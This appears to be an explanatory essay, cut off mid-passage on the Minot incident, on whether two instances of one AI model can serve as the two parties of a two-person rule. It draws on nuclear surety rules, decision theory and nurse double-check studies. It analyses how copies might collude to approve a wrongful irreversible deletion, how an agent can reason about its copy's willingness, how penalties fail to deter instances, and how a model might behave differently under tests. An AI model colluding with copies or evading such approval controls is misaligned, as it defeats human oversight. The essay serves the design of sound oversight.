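# Can two copies of one AI model satisfy a two-person rule?

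## What a two-person rule asks of the two people

A two-person rule forbids anyone to carry out a critical act alone. At least two authorized people must be present, and each must be able to notice when the other takes an incorrect or unauthorized step. The best-known two-person rules protect nuclear weapons. The US military uses the term "two-person concept" for these and "two-person integrity" for cryptographic material. Banks, hospitals and software companies apply looser versions to large payments, dangerous drugs and changes to live systems.

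Suppose a company manages its databases with an AI agent, a system that can use software tools as well as answer questions. The agent concludes that an archive of old backups is redundant and proposes to delete it. The deletion can't be undone, so company policy requires a second approval. The company sends the proposal to a second running session of the same AI model, which reads it and approves. The log now holds two approvals. To tell whether two parties have agreed or one has agreed twice, we need to know what a second approval should add, and the US nuclear rules are a good place to find out.

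### The written rule

The classic statement of the two-person concept is the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (AFI 91-104, 2013). The concept is meant to prevent anyone who is alone with a nuclear weapon, a weapon system or one of its certified critical components from committing "an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure".

AFI 91-104 is no longer in force. The U.S. Air Force (2020) merged it into a broader instruction, DAFI 91-101, which it amended in April 2022. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2023), a supplement for units in Europe and Africa with changes up to March 2024, reproduces the broader instruction and lists AFI 91-104 among the documents it superseded. The Department of the Air Force's newer *Nuclear Weapons and Systems Surety* (2026) sets general policy and contains no two-person provisions, so DAFI 91-101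 appears to still govern the two-person rule.

The Air Force has since weakened its claim, and now describes the concept as a means to "minimize and detect opportunities" for a lone individual to do something wrong. This description is more accurate, because a second person in the room makes a wrong act harder to commit and easier to notice, but not impossible.

The conditions for joining a team barely changed. A team has at least two members. Under the current text, the commander authorizes them and their supervisor verifies that each meets five conditions. Each must be certified under the Personnel Reliability Assurance Program, the military's scheme for judging who is fit for nuclear duty. Each must also know the task's surety requirements, which cover safety, security and control, so being trustworthy is not enough to qualify.

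Each member must also be able to "promptly detect an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure". Most of the rule's value comes from this condition. A reviewer who would find the error the next morning does not meet it. Detecting an incorrect act and detecting an unauthorized procedure are different skills, because a step can be technically perfect even though no one ordered it. The remaining conditions are that each member has completed nuclear surety training and has been designated for the particular task.

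Team members must keep the two-person concept in force until authorized personnel relieve them or they have secured the weapon. They must take immediate steps to stop a wrong or unauthorized act and report deviations to a supervisor at once, so it is not enough for the second person to watch and sign.

Some people who could serve separately may not serve together. The U.S. Air Force bars a team of two members who both hold only interim certification. It also forbids an entry controller, who decides who comes into a restricted area, to form a team with somebody inside it. People with access to "Sigma 14" information may not join any team that could give access to a weapon, and the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) contains the same bar. Sigma 14 is the Energy Department's category for information about the vulnerability of weapons to deliberate unauthorized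 detonation, including ways to bypass their protections. The Air Force gives no reasons for its exclusions, but the ban on interim pairs is a condition on the pair rather than on either member. One plausible reading is that a member cannot make up for an unresolved doubt about a partner when the same doubt applies to both.

Other US versions of the rule have the same core requirement. The Department of Defense's *DoD General Nuclear Weapon System Safety Rules* (1996), since cancelled, required at least two authorized persons during any operation with a nuclear weapon, unless a specific safety rule made an exception, and required both to be able to detect incorrect or unauthorized procedures. *Two-person control*, a glossary entry from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is more general. It defines the term as continuous surveillance and control of material by at least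 two authorized individuals, each able to detect incorrect procedures and familiar with the security requirements. The Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept (TPC)* concerns only access. No lone individual may have unrestricted access to a nuclear explosive or other crucial asset.

Access is also the main concern in the rules for cryptographic material. According to *Two-Person Integrity*, a military training text, the aim is to prevent anyone from having access alone to the keys that encrypt communications or to the manuals for maintaining the equipment. The rules require the constant presence of two authorized people while anyone handles the material, two combination locks on each container, and two locking devices and a physical barrier for the equipment. The locks work even if neither person could judge the other's work. An older U.S. Air Force instruction applied two-person integrity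 to all Top Secret keys and the equipment that generates them.

Buildings and hardware support both kinds of rule. NIST's *no-lone zone (NLZ)* defines a no-lone zone as a space that, whenever occupied, must contain at least two suitably cleared people who stay within sight of each other. The historian Alex Wellerstein explains in *Two-man rule* (2018) that the two launch keys in American missile silos are too far apart for one person to turn both within the short time allowed.

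The company with the backups can easily divide access between two sessions of a model by giving each session half of the permissions needed for a deletion. It is much harder to establish whether the second session adds a second judgment.

### Why the second person must be independent

The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) has one standard for preventing deliberate, unauthorized arming or launching of a weapon and another for preventing inadvertent arming or launching. The two-person concept serves both purposes, since it covers an "incorrect act or unauthorized procedure." In a third case, between the deliberate and the inadvertent, an honest and competent officer may act under threat or on a forged order. The Air Force's team conditions do not mention this case, but the act is still unauthorized, and the partner has the same duty to stop it.

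The second person is there partly to catch plain mistakes, such as a technician connecting the wrong cable. But the partner is of little use if both learned the job from the same misprinted manual, because the error will look correct to both. To catch such mistakes, the rule needs *independence of error*, meaning that one party's mistake does not make the other's more likely. Skill can't replace this independence, because two excellent technicians who share a blind spot will both miss any error within it.

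Against a lone wrongdoer, the partner's refusal to go along matters more than their ability to notice the wrongdoing, because a saboteur needs a second person who ignores the sabotage or joins in. If the two share a grievance, a loyalty or a paymaster, one's willingness to do wrong is a sign that the other may be willing too, and the rule then offers little protection even though both can see what is going on. *Independence of motive* means that one party's willingness to do wrong does not make the other's more likely.

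When a person is coerced or deceived, the problem comes from outside the pair. If a forged order goes to only one officer, the other can still question it, but an order that reaches both through the same trusted channel may deceive them both, even though neither made a mistake of their own or meant any harm. The rule therefore requires *independence of compromise*, which means that whatever deceives, corrupts or takes over one party does not thereby do the same to the other.

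The official texts now give more attention to compromise. In the 2014 manual, the last of four surety standards required adequate security of nuclear weapons. The Department of Defense's 2024 reissue of the standards instead requires the prevention of unauthorized access or actions "by physical or digital means". The Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) also requires the department and its contractors to guard against components with malicious content that could override a weapon's controls, and to assess whether weapon systems, including their code, have already been subverted. These provisions concern equipment, not the two people. But an AI instance is software, so an attacker can either feed it false information, as one would deceive an officer, or tamper with the system before anyone switches it on.

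None of the five team conditions mentions independence. Presumably the drafters saw no need to mention it, because two people have separate memories and lives, and the certification program examines each person individually. Even so, people are only partly independent of each other. Leaving the assumption of independence unstated is no longer safe once someone proposes to fill one of the two places with a machine.

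*Accountability* is a fourth requirement, different in kind from the other three, which concern how the two parties fail. The US government's Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS) defines it as the principle that an individual entrusted with equipment, keying material or information is "answerable to proper authority" for its loss or misuse. Under a two-person rule, each person must answer for failing to object to a wrong act as well as for committing one. Under the 2013 instruction, a service member who neglected the duty to stop or report a wrong act violated Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the US armed forces. Even two fully independent people could sign whatever they were given if neither ever had to answer for a signature.

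The second party in a two-person rule therefore has to meet four requirements: independence of error, independence of motive, independence of compromise, and accountability. Each kind of independence comes in degrees, and a pair can have much of one and little of another. Two strangers from different agencies may have no shared motive to conspire but still rely on the same faulty sensor.

### What two instances of one model have in common

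In the backups example, "the AI" can mean several things, and the answer depends on the meaning. A *model* is one trained set of weights, the numbers that determine how the system responds to an input. An *instance* is one running session of a model, with its own instructions, context and tools. Two or more instances of the same model are *copies*. A *model family* is a group of models from one developer that share training data, methods or a common ancestor. A developer's large and small models may belong to the same family, but they are not copies because their weights differ.

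Copies always share their weights, including everything training put in them. If the model learned something false about how backup archives work, every copy learned it. Copies also share *dispositions*, which are stable tendencies such as going along with a peer or refusing an unauthorized step. Instructions may strengthen or weaken a disposition in one session, but both copies start with the same one. If somebody tampered with the weights before release, both copies contain the tampering.

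The company can give the two instances different instructions and contexts. It can instruct the first to free up storage and the second to look for reasons against any deletion. An instance's *context* is everything it can see during its session, and a *fresh* context contains none of the other instance's reasoning. If the reviewer in the example receives only the request and the state of the archive, it has to form its own view instead of starting from the agent's, as it would if it received the agent's full argument for the deletion.

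Two sessions with identical instructions and context can still reach opposite conclusions by chance. A language model computes a probability for each possible next fragment of text, and the surrounding software usually draws one at random, so the sessions can diverge after a few words. Sessions can also differ in their tools. A reviewer that can query the storage system can check directly what the archive contains, while a reviewer without that tool has to rely on the agent's account.

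Credentials determine what each instance can do. If the two instances have separate credentials, neither can delete the archive alone. The U.S. Air Force splits access in a similar way at missile sites. During some maintenance, when the critical components are out of the launch control center, it lets one qualified team member monitor a door if two combination locks secure the entrance, serialized seals or a further split of the combinations back up the locks, and no team member ever knows both combinations. Split credentials would give the company comparable protection against an instance acting alone, but they would not prevent a second instance from approving a deletion because it made the same misjudgment as the first.

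A defender of copies can fairly reply that identical weights do not mean identical behavior. Two instances with different instructions, evidence and permissions may disagree often, and two officers from one academy also share much of their training. But the rule requires the second party to object in the particular cases where the first is wrong, ill-disposed or deceived, and frequent disagreement does not ensure that. If those failures come mostly from what an instance has in its context, a fresh context may make the reviewer much more independent. If they come mostly from the weights, the two instances remain one party however often the company rewrites the reviewer's instructions. The relative contributions of context and weights may well differ between errors, motives and compromises, and only evidence about actual models can settle the question.

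### Party or checker

An AI instance could take part in a two-person arrangement as a *party*, whose consent the act requires, or as a *checker*, which only looks for errors and reports them to those who decide. The company used its second instance as a party, because the instance's approval allowed the deletion to proceed. The instance would have been a checker if it had sent a list of doubts to two database administrators who each still had to approve the deletion.

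The U.S. Air Force already uses mechanical devices as checks. It seals certain switches, covers and levers so that anyone who breaks a seal leaves evidence of possible tampering. For critical components in storage, which nobody should be touching, it accepts approved tamper indicators as an alternative to control by a two-person team. Seals play no part in deciding whether an operation goes ahead, and they cannot stop one.

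A checker has an easier standard to meet because it doesn't replace either administrator. If it catches one in five of the errors that both administrators would have missed, the company is better off, as long as its presence doesn't make them less careful. For this, its errors need only be partly independent of theirs. Motive and accountability matter less, because the administrators still provide both. Compromise is a harder problem, because if an attacker silences the checker, it will look as though it has found nothing wrong.

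When the company counts the second instance's approval as one of the two it requires, the instance replaces a person who would have met all four requirements to some degree, and it has to make up for the loss of each. Spotting errors well is only part of that. An instance might find more faults than a tired administrator and still be a poor second party if the same false document deceives both copies, or if nobody is accountable for its approval.

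The first instance's role is also open to question. Under the Air Force's rules, someone who does not qualify for a two-person team may enter a no-lone zone to perform a specific task, but only when escorted by a complete team whose members can detect wrong acts. An agent that proposes a deletion and then carries it out could be seen as this kind of escorted worker rather than a member of the team. The company would then be one approval short even if the second instance fully counts, because an escort requires two qualified members and the company has supplied one.

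## Vetting, deterrence and mutual reporting between people and between copies

A second person gives little protection if they are willing to join in wrongdoing, so the US military investigates both people beforehand, keeps monitoring them afterwards, and requires them to report each other. It can also end the career of anyone who breaks the two-person rule, or prosecute them. Most of these measures address motive and accountability, the two requirements that a company can least assume are met when its second approver is an AI instance.

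### Choosing and watching the people

The U.S. Air Force certifies people for nuclear duty under a scheme with two branches, according to its *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024). One covers armed security forces, and the other, the Personnel Reliability Program, covers everyone else. The program's basic procedures come from the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), a manual amended in 2022. ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025), a guide for people with security clearances, still takes the eligibility criteria from that manual.

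A certifying official decides on each candidate individually, after reviewing a background investigation and the personnel file and interviewing the candidate in person. Medical staff screen the health records. Candidates must be dependable, alert, competent, emotionally stable and loyal to the United States, and must have "a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty". A reviewing official must screen and certify each certifying official before that official can certify anyone else.

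The scrutiny continues for as long as the person holds the post. Certifying officials must observe each member's behavior and performance frequently, and investigators repeat the background investigation every five years. Members agree to let officials see medical, police, employment and credit records that cover their time on and off duty. The U.S. Air Force also drug-tests every certified service member each calendar year. If a member goes unobserved for more than 60 days because of a deployment or a long leave, officials must check the records for that period and interview the member before nuclear duty resumes.

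Officials vet candidates for much besides skill. The Department of Defense treats heavy debt as a risk because an overextended person may turn to crime for money, and it treats unexplained wealth as a possible sign that someone already has. Officials also consider whether a candidate is hiding conduct that an outsider could use for blackmail. But they assess these factors one person at a time, so they check whether a candidate has debts, not whether two prospective partners owe money to the same lender.

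### Who may serve with whom

The ban on teams of two interim-certified members, however, applies to the pair. Interim certification means that investigators have not finished the background investigation the post requires. A team can therefore include one member whose investigation is unfinished, provided the partner's is complete. The Department of Defense requires officials to tell supervisors and entry controllers which members have interim certification, and to mark it on entry lists and badges.

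The bar on people with Sigma 14 access, which covers ways to bypass a weapon's protections, applies regardless of who their partner is. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2013) gave the services six months to implement the bar. Under this directive, a senior official notifies the services whenever one of their people receives Sigma 14 access, and the services track the resulting limits on assignments.

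The bar presumably exists because someone who knows how to defeat the protections should not also be able to touch the weapon, and because an ordinary partner might not recognize the crucial step. It need not imply any doubt about the person's character. The military can give the knowledge to some people and the access to others, but a company can't divide them this way between copies of a model. If the model learned in training how to defeat the safeguards on a storage system, every copy knows how, including whichever one holds the credentials.

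### The duty to report

Members of the program must report any behavior or circumstance, their own or another member's, that may affect reliability or lead to an unsafe or insecure condition. The emphasis on reporting colleagues seems to have grown. GAO's *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (1992), a review by the audit agency of the US Congress, found that the Defense Department was revising its directive to put more weight on peer reporting.

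The U.S. Air Force now requires members to report another member who "appears to be involved in" behavior or circumstances that may affect reliability, so a suspicion is enough. A member who fails to report may cast doubt on their own reliability and may face administrative action.

Violations of the two-person concept are also easy to recognize. Under the 2013 instruction, the U.S. Air Force counted it as a violation if a person alone in a no-lone zone had the *opportunity* to tamper with a weapon or critical component. The reporter did not have to show that the person had touched anything or intended harm.

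A certifying official can suspend a member for up to three months at a time and a year in all, or withdraw certification with the reviewing official's approval. The certifying official's loss of confidence in the member is sufficient grounds. The U.S. Air Force says that withdrawal is neither a punishment nor a basis for disciplinary action, which presumably makes it easier for members to report their own illness or stress. Members can be punished separately under military law, where a conviction under Article 92 can bring confinement and a dishonorable discharge.

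### A simple model of deterrence

A short calculation shows how vetting, reporting and punishment work together. Suppose that one member of a team is ready to do wrong and needs the other's help. Let *a* be the chance that the partner agrees, *g* the gain if the act succeeds, and *c* the penalty if the partner reports the proposal. Making the proposal pays only if

*a* × *g* > (1 − *a*) × *c*

or, rearranged, only if *a* is greater than *c* / (*g* + *c*). If the penalty is ten times as large as the gain, so that *g* = 1 and *c* = 10, then *a* must exceed 10/11, or about 0.91. The numbers are only illustrative, but a wrongdoer in this position needs to be very sure of the partner.

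Between strangers *a* is small, and screening makes it smaller. If *a* is 0.05, the expected gain from a proposal is 0.05 and the expected loss is 9.5. Even a very small penalty would deter this wrongdoer, because *c* only has to exceed *g* × *a* / (1 − *a*), which is about 0.05. If *a* is 0.95, *c* has to exceed 19, which is 361 times as large. Human teams fall between these cases, depending on how well the partners know each other and how much they have in common.

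In this model, a partner who refuses also reports. In practice, many people would refuse without reporting. If only one refuser in ten reports, the expected penalty falls from 10 to 1, and *a* only has to exceed 0.5 for the proposal to be worth making. The Air Force's sanction against members who stay silent matters because it makes reports more likely, and without reports even a heavy penalty has no deterrent effect.

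This calculation depends on the wrongdoer's own estimate of *a*. If the wrongdoer feels sure that the partner will agree, a partner who would refuse does not deter the attempt, though the partner may still stop the act. Estimating *a* raises a problem with copies that it does not raise with strangers.

### What a willing instance can infer about its copy

The agent in the earlier example seeks to delete the archive of backups. We now assume that the deletion is wrongful because the company has said it needs the archive. An instance is *willing* if it would go ahead given the chance, and its gain is whatever its choices work toward, such as free storage. These definitions apply whether or not the instance has feelings.

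A human wrongdoer can infer little about a stranger's willingness from their own, but an instance can infer much more about a copy's because the same weights drive both. If the agent can reason that its reviewer runs the same model, and that it is itself willing, it has grounds to expect that the reviewer will be willing too. Its estimate of *a* could then be far higher than two strangers could reach.

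This line of thought comes from decision theory, the study of rational choice. In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, a person is offered two boxes and can take both or only the second. The first holds $1,000. The second holds $1 million if a reliable predictor foresaw that the person would take only that box, and is otherwise empty. The predictor has already filled the boxes, so taking both always brings $1,000 more than taking only the second, yet people who take only the second nearly always end up with more money.

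In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), the philosopher David Lewis argued that each prisoner in the better-known Prisoner's Dilemma faces a Newcomb problem. In the dilemma, each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if both betray than if both keep quiet. A Newcomb problem requires only a process that tends to match the person's choice, not a prediction made in advance. A replica of the person in the same predicament is such a process, and the other prisoner is a rough replica. At stakes of $1,000 and $1 million, the process only has to be right slightly more than half the time for leaving the $1,000 to look better on average.

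Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, argued in his 1983 *Scientific American* columns that this kind of similarity gives people a reason to cooperate. If two people reason equally well, and both know it, each should expect the other to reach the same answer, so both should cooperate. Hofstadter called this *superrationality*. He then offered twenty friends a one-round dilemma for real money, and fourteen defected. Although he respected their reasoning, they were not similar enough, or did not trust the similarity enough, for the argument to work.

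Two copies of a model come much closer to Lewis's replica than Hofstadter's friends did. This is a problem for a company that relies on a two-person rule, because the copies would be cooperating as accomplices. But if the penalty is ten times the gain, colluding is worthwhile for an agent only if the probability that the other copy makes the same choice is above 0.91, whereas in Lewis's example the probability had to be only slightly above 0.5.

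Lewis himself thought that each prisoner should betray the other. As a *causal* decision theorist, he held that people should choose acts by their effects, and one prisoner's silence does not cause the other's. A causal decision theorist can likewise point out that the agent's willingness does not cause the reviewer's.

That is true, but it is less reassuring here than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A prisoner does better by betraying whatever the other does, so he does not need to guess the other's choice. The agent benefits from a proposal if the reviewer is willing, but the proposal backfires if the reviewer is not, so the agent must estimate the reviewer's willingness whichever theory it follows. Its own willingness is ordinary evidence for that estimate, just as a man who finds out that he is color-blind learns something about his identical twin's eyesight without affecting it.

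The theories still disagree about an undecided instance. Evidential decision theory, the main rival to causal decision theory, has the agent estimate how likely the reviewer is to agree *given that* the agent proposes. If copies nearly always match, agreement is close to certain, so the agent proposes. Causal decision theory uses the agent's current estimate, without conditioning on the proposal. An agent that gives itself only an even chance of going through with the deletion can't give its copy much better odds of agreeing, and 0.5 is well short of the 0.91 required, so it doesn't propose. Once the agent has settled on the deletion, its estimate rises, and the two theories mostly agree that it should propose.

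The difference in the two instances' roles also favors the wrongdoer. The agent risks being reported when it makes an improper proposal, but the reviewer risks much less by agreeing, because the agent has already revealed its intent. A copy that would make such a proposal should therefore be even more willing to accept one, unless it suspects a test. The company can encourage that suspicion by occasionally sending its reviewers fake improper proposals.

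The most promising objection is that copies with different contexts are in different situations, whereas Lewis's replica shares the person's predicament as well as their way of thinking. The agent may have spent hours trying to free up storage, or may have read an argument for ignoring the company's wishes. The reviewer has a fresh context and instructions to look for reasons to refuse. If the agent is willing because of its context, its willingness is weak evidence that the reviewer would be willing too.

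The model can accommodate this. Let *s* be the chance that the agent's willingness comes from the weights. Assume that in this case the copy is sure to agree, and that otherwise it agrees as rarely as a stranger, with a chance of 0.05. Then

*a* = *s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.05

With a penalty of 10, a proposal is worthwhile to the agent only if it is about 90 percent sure that its willingness comes from the weights. With a penalty of 1, the threshold falls to about 47 percent. The higher threshold is hard to meet, particularly as an instance may have no good way to tell where its willingness comes from. Fresh contexts can therefore restore a good part of the deterrence that identical weights remove, as long as the penalty is heavy. Experiments are needed to find out how real instances behave when a peer breaks the rules.

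### One evaluation for two parties

Deterrence is a second line of defense, because vetting should keep most wrongdoers off the team. The Department of Defense certifies people and software for nuclear work differently. The services certify a person through training, a proficiency evaluation and the reliability program. For software, a program manager submits evidence on design and testing to an independent technical review, and the service then certifies or rejects the product. Any significant modification requires a new certification.

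An AI approver would go through something like the software process and then take a person's place. Certifying officials judge each of two officers separately, but a single judgment would cover two instances of one model. Suppose one certified candidate in a hundred has a dangerous disposition that the screening missed. If such flaws are unrelated, both members will be flawed in about one human team in ten thousand, whereas if an approved model has the flaw, both copies have it.

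Evaluating the second instance separately with the same tests does not help, because it is like interviewing the same candidate twice. A different set of tests might find what the first set missed, but that would improve the evaluation of the model without making the two instances any less alike.

A single evaluation of a model can, however, be more thorough than any person would tolerate. An official can interview an officer, read the credit report and ask colleagues. A company can give its model ten thousand improper requests, change one detail at a time and record every approval. It can repeat these tests every night, while investigators re-examine an officer every five years. After a bad approval, the company can restore the reviewer's exact context, rerun the reviewer a hundred times and remove one document after another until the approvals stop. By contrast, an investigator trying to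 learn why an officer signed has to rely largely on what the officer remembers and is willing to admit.

An instance also lacks many of the weaknesses that the reliability program screens for, so several of the suitability factors that take up most of an official's time don't apply to it. It has no debts, doesn't drink, and has no family for a blackmailer to threaten. It won't approve a deletion out of fear of the administrator who proposed it or to repay him a favor.

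These large advantages may well be decisive for a checker, but they are less complete for a party than they look. Tests cover only the situations that testers think of, and a model that acts differently when it recognizes a test may pass them all. A person can also behave well for the examiner, but two people would have to keep up the pretense separately for a human team to fail in this way. Replay is most useful after the event, which is too late if the archive no longer exists.

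Having no debts or family also makes the model look somewhat safer than it is, because attackers have other ways to influence software. A blackmailer has to find compromising information about each officer, but an attacker who finds wording that makes the model approve can try it on every copy. Intensive testing may find that wording first, which would let the developer fix all the copies at once, but if testing misses it, they all remain exposed.

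### What a penalty could mean to an instance

The deterrence model sets *c* at 10 but does not specify the penalty. An officer could lose pay, career, reputation and perhaps liberty. An instance ends with its session in any case. If the company ends the session early, the instance loses at most the chance to finish its task, and it has already forgone that gain by failing. In that case *c* is close to zero, and so is the threshold *c* / (*g* + *c*). A proposal is then worth making if there is almost any chance that the reviewer will agree. This problem would arise just as much with two unrelated models.

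A company or developer can also take the more lasting step of retraining the model or withdrawing it from service. This deters an instance only if its choices take account of what happens to the model after the session. Even then, the penalty falls on every copy, including the one that reported its partner, whereas an Air Force member who reports a partner protects their own standing.

The strength of deterrence is the penalty multiplied by the chance that a refusing partner reports the wrongdoer. If the fate of the model affects its instances' choices, the threat of withdrawing it raises the penalty but makes a report less likely, because the reporting instance would be withdrawn too. If it doesn't affect their choices, the threat discourages neither reporting nor wrongdoing. With two people, the military can punish the offender and leave the reporter's career intact.

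Retraining does not always work against the reporter. If the reviewer reported because it is disposed to protect the archive, training that strengthens this disposition in all copies does not conflict with its goals. But the company is then relying on the model's disposition rather than on fear of a penalty. That may be a good thing to rely on, and the reliability program also looks for personal integrity first and does not count on punishment alone. However, the safeguard then depends entirely on the one evaluation that both instances share.

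Logs can also deter wrongdoing, and they do not depend on the reviewer. Suppose the reviewer is certain to agree, but later audits catch a fraction *d* of completed acts and bring the same penalty. The proposal is then worth making only if *g* is greater than *d* × *c*. With a penalty of 10 and a gain of 1, audits are enough to deter the wrongdoer if they catch more than one act in ten. A company that logs everything could easily catch more than that. Deterrence still requires a penalty that affects what the instance does. Without one, audits can uncover wrongful acts and sometimes reverse them, but they do not discourage them.

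### Who answers for the approval

Even when both members of a team are people, they are not the only ones accountable. The Department of Defense makes the commander exclusively accountable for deciding who is fit for duty under the reliability program. A commander who keeps an unstable officer on a team is accountable for that decision, and the officer is still accountable for their own actions. If an AI instance replaces the officer, nobody at the officer's level can be held accountable, so responsibility has to fall on someone outside the team.

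One candidate is the operator, which in the backups example is the company that gave the instance its credentials and let its approval count. Another is the developer, which trained the model and may be the only one able to repair a flaw in it, but knows nothing about the archive or why the company needs it. The nearest equivalent of the commander is the manager who decided that the model was fit to approve deletions. There is a good case for holding each of them to account for their own part. But both instances have the same operator, the same developer and probably the same manager, so the same people would answer for both approvals in the log.

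The company could assign each instance to a different administrator, who would answer for its approvals. If each administrator examines the proposal before the approval takes effect, the instances are only checkers. If the administrators don't, each still has a strong reason to test and configure their instance carefully, but nobody with anything to lose will have looked at the archive before it is deleted.

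## How independent two people are in practice

The comparison so far has mostly assumed that the second person looks at the work, forms a separate view and speaks up if something is wrong. Real pairs often fail to do this, so a fair comparison has to measure copies against how people actually behave. Much of the best evidence on how people check each other comes from hospitals, because outsiders can rarely watch nuclear crews at work.

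### Double checks on hospital wards

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain drugs before one of them gives the drug to a patient. In an *independent* check, the second nurse works out separately what the patient should receive and compares it with what the first has prepared. In a *primed* check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, for instance by reading out the dose and asking the second to confirm it. For an AI reviewer, the equivalent of an independent check is a review done in a fresh context.

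For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), Westbrook, Li and colleagues watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients in a children's hospital. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. The nurses checked 92.5 percent of these in the primed way and 6.5 percent incompletely or not at all. They independently checked 36 doses, or 1 percent.

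For drugs that required a double check, checking had no clear effect. The odds of an error were 11 percent lower with a double check, but the data were compatible with anything from 35 percent lower to 21 percent higher. For the other drugs, where the check was optional, nurses double-checked about a quarter of the doses, and the odds of an error were 29 percent lower with a check. The check may have caused this difference, or the nurses who asked for one may have been more careful to begin with. The nurses made too few independent checks to tell from this study what such checks achieve.

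Nurses have reasons for priming each other. According to *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's wards, primed checks had emerged as a way to get the two required signatures when staff and time were short, and were "performative at best". Some nurses also thought an independent check was unnecessary for familiar drugs and patients. One said of a dose, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". If both nurses assume this, neither will notice when the dose is wrong.

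Two people may miss an error even when they check the step that contains it. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, observers counted 29 errors that the nurses could still have caught at the double check. All 29 reached the simulated patient, including 14 where the nurses had gone over the incorrect step together.

The wider literature on double-checking is weak. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues reviewed 13 studies in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020) and rated three as good. One linked double checks to significantly fewer errors, another found no significant association, and the third measured only whether nurses followed the policy. The largest trial in the review covered 129,234 doses on three geriatric wards, and errors fell from 2.98 to 2.12 per thousand doses with double-checking. But the researchers relied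 on voluntary incident reports for some types of error. Error rates also fell on all the wards during the trial, so some of the improvement may have come from taking part.

One children's hospital in the review required double checks for every drug. Nurses there double-checked most steps at least 90 percent of the time, but the dose calculation only 30 percent of the time. An independent calculation by a second person would have been especially useful at that step.

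The review also describes a simulation in which researchers planted a wrong dose and a wrong drug for 43 pairs of nurses to check. Nurses who made independent checks found both errors more often than nurses who made primed checks. The researchers also saw junior nurses defer to senior ones. The second nurse in such a pair may notice an error and still sign, so checking independently is not enough if the second nurse won't object.

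The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US patient-safety organization, defends independent checks if hospitals use them sparingly and carry them out properly. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* makes this case and cites a 1998 study in which an independent check caught 95 percent of dispensing errors, cutting the error rate from 5 percent to 0.25 percent. That is far better than any result researchers have found at the bedside. Checking may be easier in a pharmacy, since the finished prescription can wait for a second person.

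Until recently, nobody had directly compared independent double-checking with a single nurse's check. *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking* (2026) reports a randomized trial with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. The nurses gave simulated doses with planted errors, sometimes checking alone and sometimes in independent pairs. They caught 66.3 percent of the errors alone and 77.7 percent in pairs.

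A single nurse missed 33.7 percent of the errors. If two such nurses missed errors independently, both would miss 0.337 × 0.337, or about 11 percent, but the pairs missed 22.3 percent. As a rough estimate, the second nurse caught about a third of the errors that one nurse would have missed, while a fully independent partner of equal skill would have caught about two-thirds. This is the most useful human baseline in the hospital literature, and the nurses fell well short of full independence even though they were following an independent procedure.

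Some of the shortfall probably comes from errors that are hard for anyone to see. Some of it comes from *social loafing*, working less hard because someone else is doing the same job. Nurses with less than five years' experience caught 26 percent more errors when they checked alone than when they were the first checker in a pair. Their pairs did no better than one nurse alone, catching 67 percent of errors against 73 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Experienced nurses caught 63.2 percent alone and 82.5 percent in pairs, close to the 86.5 percent that the same calculation predicts for full independence.

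### Pairs who stand to gain together

The nurses had no reason to want an error. Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, studied what happens to independence of motive when both people profit from a lie. Each pair played 20 rounds of a dice game, and nobody could check the rolls. In each round, the first person rolled and reported a number. The second saw the report, then rolled and reported too. If the reported numbers matched, each person received that number in euros, and otherwise neither received anything.

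Honest pairs would report a match in 16.7 percent of rounds, but the 20 pairs reported one in 81.5 percent. Half of the second players reported a match in every round, which would almost never happen if they were reporting honestly. People who played both parts alone reported a match in 55 percent of rounds, so they also cheated, but less.

The partners also influenced each other. Five of the first players reported a six every time, and all five of their partners reported a match every time. Among the other 15 pairs, only five second players did so. Weisel and Shalvi interpret one partner's blatant lying as a signal inviting the other to join in. In the deterrence model, the first player learned something about the partner's willingness to lie at no risk, because the partner had no one to report the lying to.

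When the second player earned a fixed €1 per round whatever the dice showed, pairs reported a match in about 42 percent of rounds, roughly half as many as before but still well above the honest rate. Fixing the first player's pay instead had nearly the same effect. An organization can therefore make a pair more honest by ensuring that only one of them benefits from wrongdoing, although some people will still lie to help a partner.

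This experiment has no checker, because the second player never sees the first player's die and has no duty to object. Experiments on the *four-eyes principle*, which requires at least two people to conduct a piece of business, come closer to a two-person rule. In *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (2011), the economist Jan Schikora used a standard bribery game and found that corrupt behavior increased when two people had to decide together. Their messages show how this happened. Arguments about personal profit dominated the discussions and crowded out concern for the people the bribe would hurt.

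Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, put the second person on the briber's side instead. They found no effect in a single round and fewer bribes when the game was repeated. Whether a second person reduces dishonesty evidently depends on the situation. But the players in these games, unlike nuclear officers, were not vetted for the role and risked little by cheating.

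### Minot and Malmstrom

Two cases show vetted military personnel failing together. In August 2007 a B-52 bomber flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana with nuclear warheads that everyone involved believed had been removed. According to the Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), the plan was to move two pylons, each holding six cruise missiles without nuclear warheads. Staff at Minot then replaced one of the two with a different pylon. They recorded the change in the movement plan, but the documents crews used for daily work still listed the original pair, and the warheads had not been removed from one of those pylons.

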